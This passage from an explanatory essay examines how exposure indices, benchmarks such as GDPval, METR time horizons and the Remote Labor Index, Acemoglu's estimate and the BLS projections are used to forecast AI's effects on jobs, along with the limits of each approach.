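Estimating $s$ from a benchmark requires counting the time spent checking the model's work. With checking included, GPT-5 saved experts about 11% of their time on GDPval's office tasks, and a model that succeeded on 85% of tasks would save them about 57%. The last two columns of the table show the formula's result for each value.

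| Source of $s$ | $s$ | Employment if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Employment if $\varepsilon = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric: all exposed computer work takes half the time | 0.47 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Logs: only the work Claude covers takes half the time | 0.17 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| GDPval at 39% success, with review | 0.11 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| GDPval at 85% success, with review | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.52 |

The rubric's figure applies only if everyone who could use AI does. Even then it may be too low, since an agent that completes a task alone saves the worker more than half the time the task takes. The figure from the logs covers one company's customers at one date and will rise as more people adopt AI. GDPval's figures cover only self-contained tasks, so a forecaster would have to multiply them by the share of the working week that such tasks fill, which nobody has measured well.

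Price helps to explain which exposed work employers hand to AI. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) combines exposure scores with workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI for each task. Its index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI adoption between occupations, against 14% for exposure alone, and the two methods disagree substantially about some 30% of workers. This comparison somewhat overstates the new index's advantage, because the cost of AI was inferred from adoption itself. Even so, a forecast based on exposure alone will misidentify many of the occupations that change first.

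### When tasks depend on one another

The table multiplies and adds task scores, which treats the tasks as separate. If a product takes equal time to write and to review, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast, output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even instant writing would only double it.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions for users to install).

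If hours stayed the same, labor per commit fell by 64% and labor per release by 23%. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a forecaster who counted commits would predict that 40% of developers' jobs would disappear, and one who counted releases would predict 12%. Releases are closer to what customers pay for. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and ship it.

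New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, and demand for that software could behave differently.

Automating some tasks can make people more valuable in the tasks that remain. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time between essential tasks, where doing any one of them badly spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over scheduling, a manager can prepare better for a difficult negotiation, and the manager's pay can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up task scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another.

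The opposite mistake is possible too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. AI can do several neighboring steps in a row, called a chain, while a person checks only the final result. In an invented example, a data scientist has AI fetch the data, analyze it and draft a report. Each check takes five minutes, and AI gets each step right 90% of the time and redoes any step or chain that fails its check. Checking all three steps separately takes about 17 minutes on average, and checking only the report takes about 7. If AI got each step right only half the time, separate checks would take 30 minutes and the chain 40.

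The two arrangements cost the same when AI succeeds on about 58% of steps. An improvement from 50% to 55% therefore does not change how the job is organized, but one from 55% to 60% makes the chain cheaper and removes two of the three checks. Chains can also include steps that a person does better than AI, because giving the step to a person would create another check. An index that scores each step on its own would therefore understate how much of the job AI takes over.

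Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested their model against O\*NET tasks, Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings and records of Claude use. The steps that AI carries out tend to be next to each other in the workflow. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, AI does fewer steps in those where the exposed steps are scattered. The researchers compare lecturing, where AI can prepare the slides and examples in one block, with tutoring, where the same activities alternate with talking to the student. The order of the steps came from a GPT model rather than from observing workers, which weakens the evidence. Neighboring steps may also resemble one another, which would make AI use cluster even if chaining steps together didn't matter.

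### Acemoglu's small estimate

The best-known calculation of AI's effect on the whole economy from exposure scores is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). In it, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add very little over ten years to total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital used to produce it.

The calculation has four inputs. About 20% of work, weighted by pay, is exposed to AI, a figure derived from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Employers would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that within ten years, a share borrowed from a study of computer vision, which leaves 4.6% of all work. In early experiments with chatbots, people saved an average of 27% of their labor on the tasks they did with AI. Labor makes up a bit more than half of costs, so total costs on those tasks fall by about 14.4%. The gain is therefore

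$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66% over the decade, about 0.06% a year.

Acemoglu then lowers the gain to 0.53%, because the experiments covered "easy" tasks, which have clear outcomes that a system can learn from. He expects smaller savings on "hard" tasks, where the right action depends on context and success has no objective measure. Evaluators say AI agents struggle with work that has the same two features, missing context and poor verifiability.

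Acemoglu was estimating output, but his inputs also give a value for $s$. Saving 27% of the labor on 4.6% of work saves 1.2% of all labor, which would change employment by less than 1% at either value of $\varepsilon$ used above.

The common objection is that the inputs, all from 2024 or earlier, are out of date. This objection is much stronger for the 4.6% share of work affected than for the 27%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts typical productivity gains at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most workplace experiments. Even among developers using the newest coding tools, labor per release fell by 23%. But agents can now attempt far more tasks than a 2023 chatbot could, and GDPval scores suggest that "hard" was too pessimistic a label for reports and spreadsheets that only people can grade. Raising the share of work affected to 30% and keeping the other inputs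 unchanged gives a gain of 4.3% over the decade, more than six times the original estimate.

Critics also dispute what the calculation includes. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four ways AI can raise productivity in Acemoglu's paper, including further automation and help with the tasks people keep. Acemoglu quantifies mainly these two. His main estimate leaves out entirely new kinds of work, which matter most for employment in the long run.

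### The official projections

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published AI exposure categories for the first time, alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. BLS ranked the occupations on five existing measures. Three, by Felten and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, and Eisfeldt and colleagues, estimate what AI could do. The other two come from Anthropic's and Microsoft's usage records. BLS took each occupation's median rank across the three estimates and across the two usage measures, then used a clustering algorithm to group the occupations by their two medians.

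The five measures are a weaker cross-check than their number suggests because three of them rely on the same rubric. Eisfeldt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric, and Anthropic's measure counts only tasks that the rubric rates as exposed, so any errors in the rubric affect all three.

BLS says the exposure categories do not forecast employment, wages, the probability of adoption, the replacement of workers, or productivity. The categories are relative, so "low" means only that an occupation is less exposed than others. The measures of what AI could do assume its abilities as of mid-2023 or earlier, and all five measures treat an occupation as a set of independent parts, with no bottlenecks.

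BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that total employment will grow by 3.5%, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million, after growing by 10.9% in the previous decade. Office and administrative support is projected to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%, the most of any major group, while computer and mathematical occupations are projected to grow by 7.3%. Both groups are near the top of most exposure rankings, but BLS expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow because it expects AI to create demand for people who build and run software. The older 2024–34 projections had the same split, with software developers up 15.8% and claims adjusters, examiners and investigators down 5.1%, according to BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026).

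By this formula, the office figure is cautious. If office employment would otherwise have grown by 3.5%, like other employment, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a 4.0% decline implies an $s$ of about 0.14 by 2035. Office support has an average exposure score of 0.60, and halving the time spent on that share of the work would give an $s$ of 0.30. That would remove about 16% of the group's 18.8 million jobs, or roughly 3 million. If $\varepsilon$ were 1.5, the same saving would add more than 3 million jobs.

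BLS could not have projected mass unemployment, because its method assumes full employment in the final year. It also assumes that productivity grows in line with past trends. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, projected output would rise and projected employment would stay the same. BLS could assume faster productivity growth in some industries than others, but it has no data on which to base the differences. It writes that if technology advances much faster than it has historically, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results". Relying on the past record of gradual change worked well for the projections up to 2023, but that record supports them now only if AI behaves like earlier technologies.

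### Extending benchmark trends

Unlike the indices, benchmarks seem to offer a way to date displacement. METR's time horizon is now about 40 hours, or one working week. It would reach a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or in about 40 months at the older rate of seven. Such forecasts are influential. According to Epoch AI, one of the methods in the *AI 2027* scenario extends time horizons to estimate when a "superhuman coder" will arrive.

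In the same 2025 analysis, Epoch AI explained why an hour-long horizon had not automated hour-long jobs. Horizons depend on the field. The same method applied to chess would have credited computers in the early 1990s with horizons of hours or days, and nobody would have concluded that they could do a day's office work. They also depend on the success rate an employer needs. With the slope $b$ equal to 1, as in the earlier examples, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success has one of about two hours at 95% and 24 minutes at 99%. (People fail too. About half of METR's paid testers failed at hour-long tasks, though often because they lacked expertise or gave up.)

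Missing context is another obstacle. A person answering an email may rely on what they learned in meetings. Giving AI the same knowledge could mean recording conversations and changing privacy rules, and better scores on a software benchmark don't bring those changes any closer.

Extending an automation rate is no safer. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Nine months later, in April 2027, it would be 29% if it rose by the same number of percentage points again, or 100% if it multiplied by the same factor again. If the odds of success multiplied by the same factor again, which keeps the rate below 100%, it would be 58%. Two scores can't show which curve is right, and agents also had more time and money for the later one. A forecast of when agents will be able to do most freelance projects therefore depends on the choice of curve as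 much as on the technology.

The models of linked tasks give another reason to doubt forecasts that follow a smooth curve, whatever its shape. If employers reorganize only when AI passes some level of reliability, steady gains in capability could produce years of little change in employment followed by a sudden shift. The small effects on jobs so far would then be a poor guide to the size of later ones.

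### Who, when and how many

Exposure indices are most useful for identifying who is affected, as long as readers don't take "affected" to mean "dismissed". To go further, Richmond combines exposure with GPT-5.4's judgments of demand and of whether the work needs a human, for example because the law requires a licensed person. The report puts 18% of American jobs at higher short-term risk of automation, 24% in occupations that will reorganize and may shrink, 12% in occupations that could grow with AI, and 46% in occupations with less immediate change. These categories are more informative than exposure scores, but they rely on a language model's judgments, and Richmond says they are not forecasts of job loss.

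A government that wants to help people also needs to know who could find other work. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations on workers' capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed and poorly placed to move to other work. That group is a better target for retraining money than exposed workers as a whole, and old and new exposure indices agree on its exposure.

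Benchmarks are more useful for forecasting timing, though mainly as early warnings. A jump in agents' success on realistic office tasks would show that automating that kind of work had become feasible, perhaps before any payroll record changed. How soon displacement follows depends on employers, and the losses may come before the gains. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models AI as making existing production more efficient and new projects easier to start. After 15 years in the model, existing products employ less labor, new activities employ more, and real wages are 4.4% higher. In one version, total hours are still 0.57% below where they would have been. A count limited to existing employers would include the losses but miss most of the new work.

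Both kinds of evidence are weak guides to the number of jobs, because demand can determine whether employment rises or falls. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (October 2026) simulates firms that can hire either people or AI workers. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when $\varepsilon$ is 1.5 and by 0.7 points when it is 4, whereas the simple formula predicts employment growth in both cases. The results probably differ because AI workers in the simulation can also fill new positions, while the formula gives all the remaining work to people. If agents become able to do whole jobs, growing demand protects workers far less than it did in the cotton mills.

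In the simulation with $\varepsilon = 1.5$, reduced hiring accounts for about 60% of job losses, and dismissals for the rest. The American payroll data and the Danish data on firms that adopted AI also show reduced hiring more than layoffs. Forecasters looking at the next few years would probably learn more from tracking hiring at firms that have adopted AI, and the prices and sales of their output, than from another exposure index or a longer benchmark.
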